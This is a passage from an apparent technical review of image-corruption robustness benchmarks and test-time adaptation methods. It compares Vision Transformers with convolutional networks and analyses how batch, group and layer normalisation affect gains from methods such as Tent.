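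Mintun and colleagues then built 512 augmentation schemes, one from each subset of the nine AugMix operations. For 12 of the 15 corruption types on CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between MSD and error was above 0.6 (1 would mean identical orderings), so a closer match generally went with a lower error. Brightness was an exception, perhaps because the feature measure represents it poorly. These experiments used small images and convolutional networks, so the correlation may be stronger or weaker for a ViT on ImageNet.

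### Gains on dissimilar corruptions

If resemblance explains the gains, the gains should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built such a test, ImageNet-C-bar (ImageNet-C̄). From 30 new corruptions, they selected the 10 farthest from ImageNet-C in their feature space. These include plasma noise, a checkerboard that hides parts of the image, concentric sine waves, sparkles, and the distortion of light passing through rippling water. To keep the new test from being harder, they set the severities so that a normally trained network had about the same average error on both sets. They fixed this procedure before looking at any augmentation results, so they didn't pick corruptions on which particular methods fail.

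The table gives plain average errors for ResNet-50 and the improvement over the baseline. DeepAugment passes images through a separate network while altering that network's internal calculations.

| Training method | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-C-bar error | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.1 | 57.7 | | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
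| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix are practically tied on ImageNet-C, but AugMix is more than 4 points better on the new set. Patch Gaussian loses almost all of its gain there and falls behind AutoAugment, which it beat by nearly 6 points on ImageNet-C.

The remaining gains are also uneven. AugMix's error on the blue noise sample corruption falls from 68.6% to 43.2%, which accounts for almost half of its total gain on ImageNet-C-bar. This corruption resembles impulse noise, and its large measured distance may be a failure of the feature measure. On the corruptions other than blue noise sample and checkerboard, AugMix has an error of 54.3% and the baseline 57.4%, while AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian are level with the baseline.

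The most useful results for comparing architectures come from networks whose robustness doesn't depend mainly on augmentation. A small ViT had an error of 44.5% on ImageNet-C and 41.1% on ImageNet-C-bar. Its lead over the baseline ResNet-50 grew from 13.6 points on the first set to 16.6 on the second, which would be surprising if the lead came from training images that happened to resemble ImageNet-C. ResNeSt-50, a modernised ResNet, had almost the same errors as the ViT (44.4% and 41.6%), so the ViT's lead isn't evidence that attention is more robust than convolution.

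More recent results on small images also show smaller gains on dissimilar corruptions, but only with some augmentations. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, trained a convolutional network on Tiny ImageNet with several recipes. AugMix raised its accuracy by 11.5 points on the standard corruptions and by 3.0 on the dissimilar ones, while Mixup and CutMix together raised it by 5.7 and 7.1 points. On CIFAR-10, Mixup and CutMix raised accuracy by 3.1 points on the standard corruptions and 9.8 on the dissimilar ones.

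Since the DeiT recipe includes both Mixup and CutMix, heavy augmentation in a ViT recipe doesn't necessarily make the model's ImageNet-C score misleading. ImageNet-C may even underestimate some of the augmentation's benefit.

Training augmentations can still resemble the benchmark's corruptions even when they exclude its noise types. Siedel and colleagues excluded those types when they added noise to a CIFAR-10 recipe, and accuracy still rose by 12.2 points on the standard corruptions but only 3.0 on the dissimilar ones. They also fine-tuned a pretrained ViT on Tiny ImageNet with random operations, erased patches and noise. It gained 3.1 points on the standard set and 1.6 on the dissimilar one, while a ResNeXt trained from scratch with the same augmentations gained 12.8 and 6.0. Both networks gained about half as much on the dissimilar set as on the standard one, which gives no sign that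 ViTs are more prone to fitting the benchmark.

Training on the test distortion is reasonable when the damage is known in advance, as with a camera that has a known fault. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (Alexis, Giannopoulos and Gunopulos, 2026) trained a separate ViT for each of several kinds of missing pixels, noise and blur, and tested it on the same kind at the same strength.

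### Pretraining on web images

Training data can also contain the test distortions without any augmentation. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C is no longer unfamiliar to models trained on huge web collections, because these already contain blurred, noisy, foggy and heavily compressed pictures. Their main example is LAION, a family of public datasets with up to several billion captioned web images. Researchers use it to train models with CLIP, a method that teaches a network to match images with their captions.

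They searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related words, and easily found pictures with similar damage. They also measured the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the average and spread of image features in two collections. The FID between LAION and ImageNet-C was about 40, compared with about 70 between LAION and their own new test set.

These findings support the claim that models were trained on such images, but they don't show how much the exposure helps. FID compares whole collections and does not count how many LAION pictures are blurred or foggy. Measuring the effect on ImageNet-C scores would require two otherwise identical models, one trained without the damaged pictures. ImageNet's photographs also came from the web and are JPEG files, so the difference in exposure between these models and those trained only on ImageNet is one of degree.

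Even so, if a web-trained ViT beats an ImageNet-trained ResNet on fog and JPEG compression, the reason may just be that the ViT was trained on more foggy and compressed pictures. That possibility makes the better score weaker evidence of wider robustness.

### Six artificial distortions

LAION-C uses distortions that are unlikely to occur even on the web, each at five strengths:

- Mosaic divides the image into tiles, from 4 × 4 up to 28 × 28, and replaces each with another photograph of similar average colour.
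- Glitched shifts parts of the image sideways and misaligns the colour channels.
- Vertical lines redraws the image with short coloured strokes.
- Geometric shapes covers it with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles, stars and other figures.
- Stickers pastes on 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs.
- Luminance checkerboard lightens and darkens alternate cells of a 14 × 14 grid.

Li and colleagues applied these to 4,368 ImageNet validation photographs, producing 131,040 images. They grouped 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat and tool, so that people could take the test too. Nineteen participants completed 11,400 trials in a darkened laboratory. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose a class.

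The researchers evaluated 58 vision models and two multimodal chat models. The table shows a selection. Clean accuracy is measured over 1,000 classes and LAION-C accuracy over 16, so guessing gives about 6% on LAION-C. EVA and BEiT-v2 are ViTs pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images.

| Model or observer | Pretraining images | Clean accuracy | LAION-C | Stickers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 30 million, merged from several datasets | 89.8 | 67.5 | 53.4 |
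| ViT-L/14 | CLIP, 400 million web images | 88.3 | 57.8 | 22.4 |
| ViT-H/14 | CLIP, LAION | 88.6 | 57.3 | 24.6 |
| ConvNeXt-XXL | CLIP, LAION | 88.6 | 54.8 | 20.8 |
| BEiT-v2-L | ImageNet | 87.4 | 47.7 | 43.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21K | 85.5 | 47.1 | 17.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | CLIP, LAION | 87.6 | 42.3 | 23.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | CLIP, LAION | 85.4 | 36.4 | 19.2 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | none | 82.3 | 33.2 | 12.2 |
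| ResNet-50, modern recipe | none | 81.2 | 19.9 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o | not given | | 54.1 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | not given | | 50.2 | 38.1 |
| Best human | | | 55.2 | 35.7 |
| Average human | | | 47.0 | 29.1 |

ViT-B/16 is 27 points more accurate than ResNet-50, but it had far more training data. When the training data are more similar, neither convolutional networks nor Vision Transformers are consistently ahead. Among the models pretrained on LAION, ConvNeXt-B beats ViT-B/32 by 5.9 points, but at larger sizes ViT-H/14 beats ConvNeXt-XXL by 2.5. Pretraining on web data doesn't guarantee a good result either. ViT-B/16, pretrained on ImageNet-21K, beats the LAION-pretrained ViT-B/32 by almost 11 points, although its smaller patches may explain part of that.

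GPT-4o comes close to the best human, and Gemini 1.5 Pro beats the average human. Both received a prompt listing the 16 classes and classified a subset of 48,000 images. Both models date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to current multimodal models.

The best vision models beat the best human overall, but people were slightly ahead on mosaic and glitched images. People were far behind on luminance, shapes and stickers. At the strongest setting, stickers cover about 92% of the object, so a correct answer may depend on the background, which Li and colleagues consider likely for some models. A high score on such images does not necessarily mean that the model recognises the object despite the damage.

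LAION-C also resembles training to some extent. Of the 16 vision models with detailed scores, the four trained to fill in hidden image regions scored between 34.6% and 53.4% on stickers, while the other 12 scored at most 24.6%. Covering a photograph with stickers is similar to hiding parts of it, so this looks like the same effect that Mintun's group found for augmentation. The pattern doesn't extend to geometric shapes, where the EVA models did very well but the BEiT-v2 models scored below 12%.

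ViT-L/14 scored 98.6% on the checkerboard distortion and ViT-B/16 only 71.4%, even though the checkerboard's cells on a 224-pixel image are exactly the size of ViT-B/16's patches and don't line up with ViT-L/14's. Any benefit from alignment is therefore not the main advantage ViTs have on this distortion.

A model might score poorly on distorted images because the distortion destroyed the information needed to classify them. To check this, the researchers fine-tuned ViT-H/14 on training photographs with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaic and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines, so the distorted images still contain much of that information.

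Model rankings on LAION-C and ImageNet-C are similar but not identical. Across 40 models, Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs in the same order on both tests minus the share in opposite orders, was 0.66. Ignoring ties, about 83% of pairs kept their order and 17% switched. The calculation included only models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, which excludes networks like the standard ResNet-50, at about 39%. The result therefore applies to strong modern models and doesn't show whether the gap between an old ResNet and a ViT would persist.

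### Realistic changes of gradually increasing strength

LAION-C avoids familiar distortions by using deliberately unrealistic ones. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) instead uses an image generator to produce realistic changes whose strength can increase gradually. It tests 14 changes, eight of style (such as painting, cartoon and tattoo) and six of weather (such as snow, fog and sandstorm).

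For each change and each of 100 ImageNet classes, they trained a small add-on to the generator's weights, called a LoRA adapter. If θ is the original weights, the altered generator uses

θ* = θ + s · θ_LoRA,

where s sets the strength. With s = 0 the generator draws an ordinary picture of the class, and larger values add more snow, for example. The adapter stays off for the first quarter of the generation steps, in which the layout takes shape, so the object keeps roughly the same form and position. Automatic filters then remove pictures that no longer show the right object. In a check by human viewers, about 1% of the remaining images did not show their class.

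The table compares five architectures of similar size trained only on ImageNet. VMamba is a state-space model, which reads image patches in sequence and keeps a running summary instead of comparing every pair of patches. DeiT3 is a ViT trained with a newer recipe than DeiT's. CE and relative CE follow the ImageNet-C formulas, but are scaled so that AlexNet scores 1 instead of 100.

| Model | Relative CE | CE | Accuracy without change (%) | Accuracy at the strongest setting (%) |
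|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMamba | 0.574 | 0.371 | 91 | 80 |
| DeiT3-B | 0.610 | 0.396 | 91 | 79 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.686 | 0.359 | 93 | 79 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.790 | 0.498 | 89 | 73 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.926 | 0.569 | 87 | 69 |

Dünkel and colleagues conclude from the relative CE that VMamba is more robust than CNNs and Transformers, that DeiT3 is more robust than ConvNeXt, and that ConvNeXt is more robust than a baseline ViT. The last conclusion holds on both scores. The other two depend on relative CE, which is lower for models that lose less accuracy. ConvNeXt has the lowest plain CE of the five, and its average accuracy, rounded to the nearest percentage point, is at least as high as DeiT3's at every strength. It loses more accuracy than DeiT3 only because it starts higher. When the researchers corrected for each model's accuracy on unchanged images, ConvNeXt was more robust than DeiT3.

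Training also changes the results for a single architecture. Pretraining ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-21K lowered its relative CE from 0.926 to 0.722, and MoCo v3, a method that learns from ImageNet images without labels, lowered it to 0.669. Both differences are larger than the gap between DeiT3 and ConvNeXt.

Increasing the corruption strength gradually also reveals differences that an average hides. With the painting style, the baseline ViT lost less accuracy than the other architectures at low strength but more at high strength. Model rankings changed in a similar way when the researchers ran ImageNet-C's contrast corruption at seven strengths, so this isn't specific to generated pictures. They also recorded each picture's failure point, the lowest strength at which a model misclassifies it. Failures accumulated gradually under snow, but many models failed suddenly at one strength of the cartoon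 style, possibly because they began to classify pictures as "comic book", which is an ImageNet class.

Generated images have their own drawbacks because the generator can change other things along with the snow, and a classifier may react to traces of the generation process. Accuracy also drops far less on these images than under ImageNet-C's heavy corruptions, so the two benchmarks cover different levels of difficulty.

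ImageNet-3DCC makes synthetic corruptions more realistic without generating new pictures. It estimates how far away each part of the scene in a photograph is, so its fog can thicken with distance and its blur can depend on depth. ImageNet-C's fog covers near and far objects alike.

Researchers now use such sets alongside ImageNet-C. In *Later Is Better*, Cha, Yoon and Lee (2026) tested a way to speed up ViTs by discarding tokens mainly in the later layers. With computation cut by 26%, DeiT-S's accuracy on severity-5 ImageNet-C images was 1.17 points higher with this method than when tokens were discarded evenly across layers. Accuracy also improved on ImageNet-C-bar and ImageNet-3DCC. The method involves no retraining, so the gain cannot come from training on images that resemble the test images.

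### Predicting accuracy on natural photographs

There is only weak evidence that an ImageNet-C score predicts how a model will do on ordinary photographs that differ from its training data. Taori and colleagues found that synthetic robustness measures were "at most weakly predictive" of robustness to the natural shifts they had available. Among the methods they examined, only training on more diverse data improved robustness to several natural shifts. A ViT that leads a ResNet on added noise and blur may therefore not lead on newly collected photographs.

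The choice of corruptions may be part of the problem. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) describes a method for selecting sets of synthetic corruptions, and the resulting sets predicted natural robustness better than existing benchmarks. Mintun and colleagues suggest that studies may disagree about the value of synthetic tests because robustness carries over only when the synthetic and natural changes look alike. They did not test this on real-world corruptions, but it fits their results on augmentation.

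A synthetic test that predicts wider robustness poorly is still useful, because it offers control that natural photographs lack. On ImageNet-C, the clean and foggy versions of a photograph show the same object from the same angle, so any loss of accuracy comes from the fog function. Photographs taken in real fog also differ in place, time and camera. Dünkel and colleagues had this problem when they compared their generated weather images with OOD-CV, a set of real photographs sorted by condition. A ResNet-50 did worse on the real photographs, and they attribute part of the difference to image quality, image size and noise.

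This control makes ImageNet-C useful for diagnosis. If a ViT and a ResNet differ much more on pixelation than on brightness, a researcher can vary the pixel size, change one part of the model and test it on the same photographs again.

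## What adaptation changes in models with batch, group and layer normalisation

How much a model gains from test-time adaptation (TTA) depends heavily on its normalisation layers. Two mechanisms produce most of the published gains. The first replaces the stored statistics in BN layers, so it can't help a standard ViT, which has no BN layers. The second trains the affine parameters, which BN, GN and LN layers all have.

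### Re-estimating the statistics of a BN layer

When a corruption shifts a channel's mean and variance, the values stored in a BN layer no longer fit. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, blend the stored values with new ones computed from n test images:

mean = N/(N + n) · training mean + n/(N + n) · test mean.

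They blend the variances in the same way. N is the number of images that the training statistics count as in the blend. With N = 0, the layer uses only the test images' statistics, and with a very large N, the model behaves like the unadapted one.

Suppose a channel has a mean of 2 and a variance of 4 on clean images, and fog changes these to 5 and 1. The last two columns of the table show the layer's output, before it applies the affine parameters, for an average foggy value (5) and for a value one standard deviation higher (6). The corresponding outputs for clean images are 0 and 1.

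| Statistics used | Mean | Variance | Output for 5 | Output for 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored training values | 2 | 4 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| Blend, N = 16, n = 8 | 3 | 3 | 1.15 | 1.73 |
| Blend, N = 16, n = 32 | 4 | 2 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Test images only | 5 | 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Many BN layers in a ResNet feed a ReLU activation, which sets negative values to 0. If this channel's values are normally distributed and the affine parameters have no effect (γ = 1, β = 0), ReLU sets half of them to 0 on clean images. On foggy images, normalising with the stored statistics reduces that share to about 0.1%, so the next layer receives inputs very different from those in training. Normalising with the test statistics brings the share back to half.

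The blends correct only part of the shift, but they are safer when n is small, because a mean taken over a few images depends partly on their content. Schneider and colleagues recommend an N between 8 and 128 when there are fewer than 32 test images.

### Results for ResNet-50

Schneider and colleagues adapted the standard torchvision ResNet-50 to batches of images that shared one corruption type and severity. Its mCE fell from 76.7 to 71.4 with one test image, to 65.0 with eight, and to 62.2 with all 50,000. Average accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. The 14.5-point drop in mCE required no training and is larger than the 10-point drop that a modern training recipe produced with the same architecture.

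Blending in the training statistics matters most for small batches. Without them (N = 0), the model needed batches of about eight images just to match its unadapted score, and came close to the full gain with 16 to 32.

All 25 torchvision models in the study improved, typically by about 10 points. Re-estimation can also change which checkpoint looks best. A ResNet-50 trained with AugMix had a worse mCE than one trained with adversarial noise before adaptation (65.3 against 63.4), but a better one after full adaptation (51.0 against 53.6).

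Because re-estimation changes no weights, Schneider and colleagues infer that the features the model relies on are still present in the corrupted images. They also suggest that shifts in means and variances explain most of the loss in performance. Their ResNet-50 result supports a weaker claim. The shifts may predict how much accuracy a model loses, but correcting the statistics recovers only 11.5 of the roughly 37 points that ResNet-50 loses to corruption, or less than a third.

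In *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020) tested the same idea with N = 0 and reached an mCE of 60.28 with ResNet-50. This doesn't show that their version is better than the one that scored 62.2, because they trained their own checkpoint and evaluated it on all 19 corruption types without stating which ones they included in the mCE.

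Their other experiments help explain the gain. In one, they computed statistics from the first batch of each corrupted set and reused them for all later batches. Results were only slightly worse, so the benefit comes mainly from capturing how a corruption shifts the channels, and much less from having the statistics of the exact images being classified. In another, on CIFAR-10-C, they re-estimated only the last BN layer, and the network did worse than when every layer used its stored statistics. Correcting the last layer evidently can't make up for shifts in all the earlier ones.

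Re-estimating the batch normalisation statistics from test images lowers accuracy when there is no corruption to correct. On ImageNet-V2, a set of newly collected photographs, it lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 62.0% to 58.3%. The stored statistics still fit these images, so estimating them again from a test batch only adds noise.

### Why GN and LN models cannot use this method

Group and layer normalisation already compute their statistics from the test image, so they have no stored values to replace, and re-estimating the statistics would leave the predictions unchanged. A table that reports re-estimation for both a ResNet with batch normalisation and a ViT will show a large gain for the ResNet and none for the ViT, but this difference does not measure how well the ViT can adapt by other methods.

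Schneider and colleagues compared ResNets that use batch normalisation with versions that use group normalisation or Fixup, a way of setting the initial weights so that a ResNet can be trained without batch normalisation. The table gives each model's mean corruption error (mCE).

| Network | GN | Fixup | BN, stored statistics | BN, re-estimated statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 72.4 | 72.0 | 76.7 | 62.2 |
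| ResNet-101 | 67.6 | 68.2 | 69.0 | 59.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 65.4 | 67.6 | 69.3 | 58.0 |

Without adaptation, GN is better than BN by 1.4 to 4.3 points, but with re-estimated statistics BN is better by 7.4 to 10.2 points. The last column is useful for someone with many images that share the same corruption, such as frames from a camera in steady fog. It is not a like-for-like comparison of the networks, because the adapted BN models use many test images for each prediction, while the GN models use only one.

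ResNet-50 with Fixup, which computes no normalisation statistics, is as robust as ResNet-50 with GN. This also complicates the explanation that GN beats unadapted BN because it computes fresh statistics for each image. Avoiding badly fitting stored statistics may matter more than having fresh ones, although GN does better than Fixup in the largest network.

GN already uses the corrupted image, yet it falls far behind re-estimated BN. One likely reason is that GN doesn't correct each channel separately. In a ResNet-50 stage with 256 channels, it computes one mean for every eight channels. If fog raises one channel by 4 and leaves the other seven alone, the group's mean rises by 0.5, and 3.5 of the shift remains. BN with new statistics removes the whole shift. LN in a ViT-Base averages over 768 features, so it would reduce the same shift of 4 by only about 0.005. GN and LN do cancel changes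 that affect a whole group of features equally.

This fits the interpretation of Schneider and colleagues, who suggest that corruption also shifts the internal values of models without BN, but that the model's parameters absorb the shift. The shift is then harder to fix because there is no stored number to correct.

### How Tent works

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, introduced the best-known method of the second kind. Tent (short for "test entropy") adjusts a model so that its predictions become more confident. If the model gives class c the probability p(c), the loss for one image is the entropy

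H = −Σ over c of p(c) · log p(c).

Entropy is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one class, and highest when every class is equally likely. With three classes, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 have an entropy of about 0.90, and 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02 have an entropy of about 0.37. Tent needs no labels because the entropy formula uses only the model's predictions.

The gradient shows what the loss rewards. Write z(c) for the class score from which the model computes p(c). A small step that lowers the entropy changes each score in proportion to

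p(c) · [log p(c) + H].

This is positive only for classes whose probability is above e^(−H), which is about 0.41 in the first example. The class at 0.6 gains probability and the other two lose it. Tent reinforces the model's existing predictions, so it works only if confident predictions are usually right. On CIFAR-100-C, Wang and colleagues found that predictions with lower entropy had lower error rates, and that stronger corruption raised both entropy and loss.

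Tent changes only the scale γ and shift β of each normalisation layer, which make up less than 1% of the parameters. For a BN model it starts by discarding the stored statistics, then repeats four steps:

1. The network processes a batch, and each BN layer computes its mean and variance from that batch.
2. The network outputs its predictions, which count towards the result.
3. Tent computes the gradient of the average entropy with respect to γ and β.
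4. It updates γ and β, which then apply to the next batch.

An update therefore doesn't help the images that produced it, unless the network processes them again. On ImageNet-C, Wang and colleagues used batches of 64 images and a learning rate of 0.00025.

For a single image, the loss has a useless solution, which is to give the most likely class a probability of 1. Sharing γ and β across a batch makes this solution harder to reach but does not rule out collapse.

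In a GN or LN model, step 1 is the same calculation as in ordinary testing. Steps 3 and 4 work as before, so Tent can run on these models, but it changes how normalisation statistics are calculated only in BN models.

### How much of Tent's gain comes from statistics alone

For a BN network, the natural baseline for Tent is to re-estimate the normalisation statistics without training. On ImageNet-C, Wang and colleagues report an average error of 49.9% with new statistics alone and 44.0% with Tent. They describe this as an 18% relative improvement, but the two figures give 12%.

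Splitting the whole gain also requires the unadapted score. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (Rusak, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) lists all three scores for one ResNet-50. The table shows them beside the CIFAR results from the Tent study, which are for severity 5 and a 26-layer ResNet.

| Test set and measure | Unadapted | New statistics only | Tent | Share of gain from statistics |
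|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, mCE | 76.7 | 62.2 | 53.5 | 63% |
| CIFAR-10-C, error (%) | 40.8 | 17.3 | 14.3 | 89% |
| CIFAR-100-C, error (%) | 67.2 | 42.6 | 37.3 | 82% |

Most of the improvement listed under Tent in a results table therefore comes from replacing the batch-norm statistics. On ImageNet-C, the affine updates contribute 8.7 of the 23.2 points. If Tent improved a ViT by 9 points and this ResNet-50 by 23, entropy minimisation would have helped the two models about equally.

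Even the 8.7 points may not carry over to a model without batch normalisation. When Wang and colleagues updated only the affine parameters, without re-estimating the statistics, errors were higher, and the method could fail to beat re-estimation alone. The new statistics seem to give the affine updates a better starting point.

The part of the gain due to new statistics comes from BN layers, whichever architecture contains them. Wang and colleagues also tested two versions of SAN, a network built on self-attention, on CIFAR-100-C. New BN statistics cut the error of one from 55.3% to 39.7%, and Tent cut it further to 36.7%. The other's error fell from 48.0% to 31.8%, then to 29.2% with Tent. A network with attention and BN benefits in much the same way as a ResNet with BN. Someone comparing a standard ResNet with a standard ViT could easily mistake this effect of BN for a difference between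 convolution and attention.

The two mechanisms also affect confidence differently. Nado and colleagues found that re-estimation made ResNet-50 slightly less confident on ImageNet-C and more accurate at a given level of confidence. Entropy minimisation is designed to raise confidence. When Rusak and colleagues used it to adapt ResNet-50, calibration error, the typical gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from 2.3 to 10.6. Someone who uses the model's confidence to decide when to ask a human may therefore prefer re-estimation, even though it is less accurate.

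### The BigTransfer ResNet-50

If the affine parameters were equally useful in every model, a ResNet with GN should gain several points from methods like Tent. Rusak and colleagues tested this on a BigTransfer ResNet-50, which has GN layers. They used a distilled checkpoint from the timm library, which had been trained to imitate another model.

Besides entropy minimisation, they used robust pseudo-labelling, which treats the model's first guess as the correct label. If p is the probability of that guess, the loss is

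(1 − p^q) / q,

with q = 0.8 in this experiment. Compared with the usual loss for labelled data, it multiplies each image's influence by p^q. A guess with a probability of 0.9 keeps 92% of its influence, and one with a probability of 0.1 keeps only 16%, so doubtful labels do less damage.

Robust pseudo-labelling lowered the BigTransfer model's mCE only from 55.0 to 54.4. Entropy minimisation raised the mCE to 56.4, even though it had slightly improved the score on the held-out corruptions used for tuning.

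The small gain could be due to GN, or the checkpoint may have had less to gain because it was already fairly robust: its unadapted mCE of 55.0 is far better than the usual 76.7. Other checkpoints in the study help distinguish these explanations. The last column of the table excludes the gain from new BN statistics, because a GN model could not have had it. The statistics-only score for the ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix comes from Schneider and colleagues.

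| Checkpoint | Layer | Unadapted mCE | New statistics only | Robust pseudo-labelling | Gain beyond statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, BigTransfer | GN | 55.0 | not possible | 54.4 | 0.6 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | BN | 53.6 | 45.4 | 41.7 | 3.7 |
| ResNeXt-101, Instagram pretraining | BN | 51.7 | 51.8 | 40.9 | 10.9 |
| ResNeXt-101, standard | BN | 66.6 | 56.8 | 43.2 | 13.6 |
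| ResNet-50, standard | BN | 76.7 | 62.2 | 50.5 | 11.7 |

The BigTransfer model's strong starting point does not explain its small gain, because two models that start with a better mCE gain more. The Instagram model gains nothing from new statistics, but pseudo-labelling improves it by almost 11 points. The ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, which starts only slightly ahead of the BigTransfer model, has a remaining gain of 3.7 points. That is six times the BigTransfer gain but much smaller than the standard ResNet-50's, so some kinds of robust training may leave less to gain from adapting the affine parameters.

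That makes GN the more likely explanation but doesn't prove it. The BigTransfer checkpoint also differs from the others in its pretraining and in being distilled, and Rusak and colleagues couldn't test BigTransfer with BN because no such weights are available.

They also compared a more closely matched pair on CIFAR-10-C, a small Wide ResNet (a ResNet variant) with either BN or GN. Adaptation cut the BN version's error from 25.8% to 13.1%, but the GN version's only from 18.6% to 18.0%, so GN went from about 7 points ahead to about 5 points behind. GN's small gain can't be due to a lack of room for improvement, since the adapted BN network shows that this architecture can reach an error well below 18%. However, part of BN's gain must again come from its statistics, and the table of results does not separate that part.

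Entropy minimisation and pseudo-labelling, applied to the affine parameters, barely improved the two GN networks that Rusak and colleagues tested. The ViT they tested, which also has no BN, adapted well, so the GN result doesn't extend to every model without BN.

### Broad pretraining and CLIP's ResNets

Re-estimation can also fail on BN models, especially those trained on very large collections. It did not improve the Instagram ResNeXt-101 in the table, which was pretrained on 3.5 billion images, and a larger version in the study by Schneider and colleagues got worse, with mCE rising from 45.7 to 47.3. Nado and colleagues also found a loss for an EfficientNet pretrained on 300 million images. They suspect that the pretraining images already included many that resemble ImageNet-C. The stored statistics would then reflect such images, and a small test batch could only give a poorer estimate.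 Neither study checked the training images for these distortions. LAION-C was designed to address the same concern, that models may have already seen the test distortions in training.

The effect is much larger for networks trained with CLIP on captioned web images. In *A Lost Opportunity for Vision-Language Models*, Döbler, Marsden and colleagues (2024) recomputed the BN statistics of two CLIP ResNets on batches of 64 test images. The average error rose from 50.2% to 74.1% for the ResNet-50 and from 46.8% to 71.0% for the ResNet-101. These averages cover ImageNet-C and other datasets, including sketches, pets, food and satellite photographs, so the increase on corrupted images alone could be larger or smaller.

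Döbler and colleagues suggest two possible causes, CLIP's much larger training batches and its much broader training data. The test sets may be a third. Satellite photographs have much in common, so subtracting the mean of a batch of them removes some of what distinguishes them from other pictures. A classifier trained only on satellite photographs wouldn't need that information, but CLIP might, because it compares each image with text descriptions. None of these explanations has been tested directly.

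Döbler and colleagues judged ResNets unsuitable for the rest of their study because most adaptation methods recompute BN statistics, so they continued with ViTs. That is sensible for choosing a CLIP model to adapt, but it leaves open whether a CLIP ResNet could gain from affine updates if it kept its stored statistics. A comparison of Tent on CLIP's ResNet and ViT would also need a separate result for recomputing the statistics, since this could cause the ResNet to lose more than 20 points before the first affine update took effect.

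### Methods that do not rely on BN

Feature alignment is another way to address the shifts that remain in GN and LN models. The parameter β in either layer could cancel a channel's shift, but entropy doesn't measure how far the channel has moved, and minimising it only makes predictions more confident. Feature alignment provides a target by storing a summary of the features that clean training images produce, then adjusts the model until test images produce similar ones. Kojima and colleagues designed class-conditional feature alignment, which compares features class by class, for Vision Transformers.

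This calculation does not need a BN layer, but it does need a summary computed from the training data, which released checkpoints seldom include. Results for Feature Restoration, another alignment method, suggest that this extra information is valuable. Rusak and colleagues quote results in which it reduced a ResNet-18's error on CIFAR-10-C from 42.4% to 10.6%. Entropy minimisation reduced the error of their own ResNet-18 only to 12.9%, even though that model had a much lower error of 25.5% before adaptation. Feature Restoration's designers say it suits changes in how a camera records a scene, but not changes that require new features.

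Other methods change the training to prepare the network for adaptation. Meta Test-Time Training reduced the error of a small Wide ResNet with GN on CIFAR-10-C from 35.7% to 24.4%. Entropy minimisation and pseudo-labelling gained only 0.6 points on the same architecture, compared with 11.3 here, so a GN network can adapt substantially. But the adapted network was still less accurate than the one Rusak and colleagues trained in the ordinary way, which had an error of 18.6% before any adaptation.

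Which parameters a method may change also matters. Rusak and colleagues took a small ViT pretrained with DINO, which trains a network without labels to match a teacher network's outputs, and adapted it by continuing the same training on the corrupted images. The table compares its mCE with that of a ResNet-50 adapted by robust pseudo-labelling. For the ResNet-50, they reported this comparison only on the held-out corruptions.

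| Parameters changed | ViT-S/16, test corruptions | ResNet-50, held-out corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3 | 69.5 |
| Affine parameters | 51.8 | 48.9 |
| All weights | 43.5 | 51.5 |

The ViT gained 10.5 points when only its affine parameters changed, so a model without BN can benefit a great deal from these updates. It gained almost 19 when all its weights could change. ResNet-50 did worse when all its weights changed than when only its affine parameters did. The scores can't be compared directly across columns because the losses and corruption types differ. Still, a study that restricts every backbone to affine updates, as Tent does, may be using a setting that suits the ResNet but works poorly for the ViT.

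Some recent methods keep Tent's general approach and add safeguards. ROID gives more weight to predictions that are confident and varied, and continually mixes the original parameters back into the adapted model. CMF replaces this fixed mixing with a Kalman filter, a statistical method for combining an old estimate with new evidence. Döbler and colleagues ran both on CLIP's ViTs, with the corruption types presented one after another, and the table gives the ImageNet-C errors.

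| Model | Unadapted | Tent | ROID | CMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 73.8 | 75.4 | 65.7 | 66.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 58.6 | 56.1 | 51.4 | 50.6 |

Tent made the smaller ViT slightly worse, but ROID and CMF improved it by about 8 points. The smaller ViT has no stored statistics to correct, so all of this gain comes from changing weights. Someone who tested only Tent might have wrongly concluded that the model could not adapt to corrupted images.

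A BN layer that computes test statistics needs a whole batch in memory at once, because each image's output depends on the others. A model without BN, such as a ViT, can process images one at a time, add up their gradients and update its weights after every 64 images, for example. Döbler and colleagues note that this gives the same update as a batch of 64 with no extra computation and much less memory.

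## How batch size, mixing and image order change the ranking

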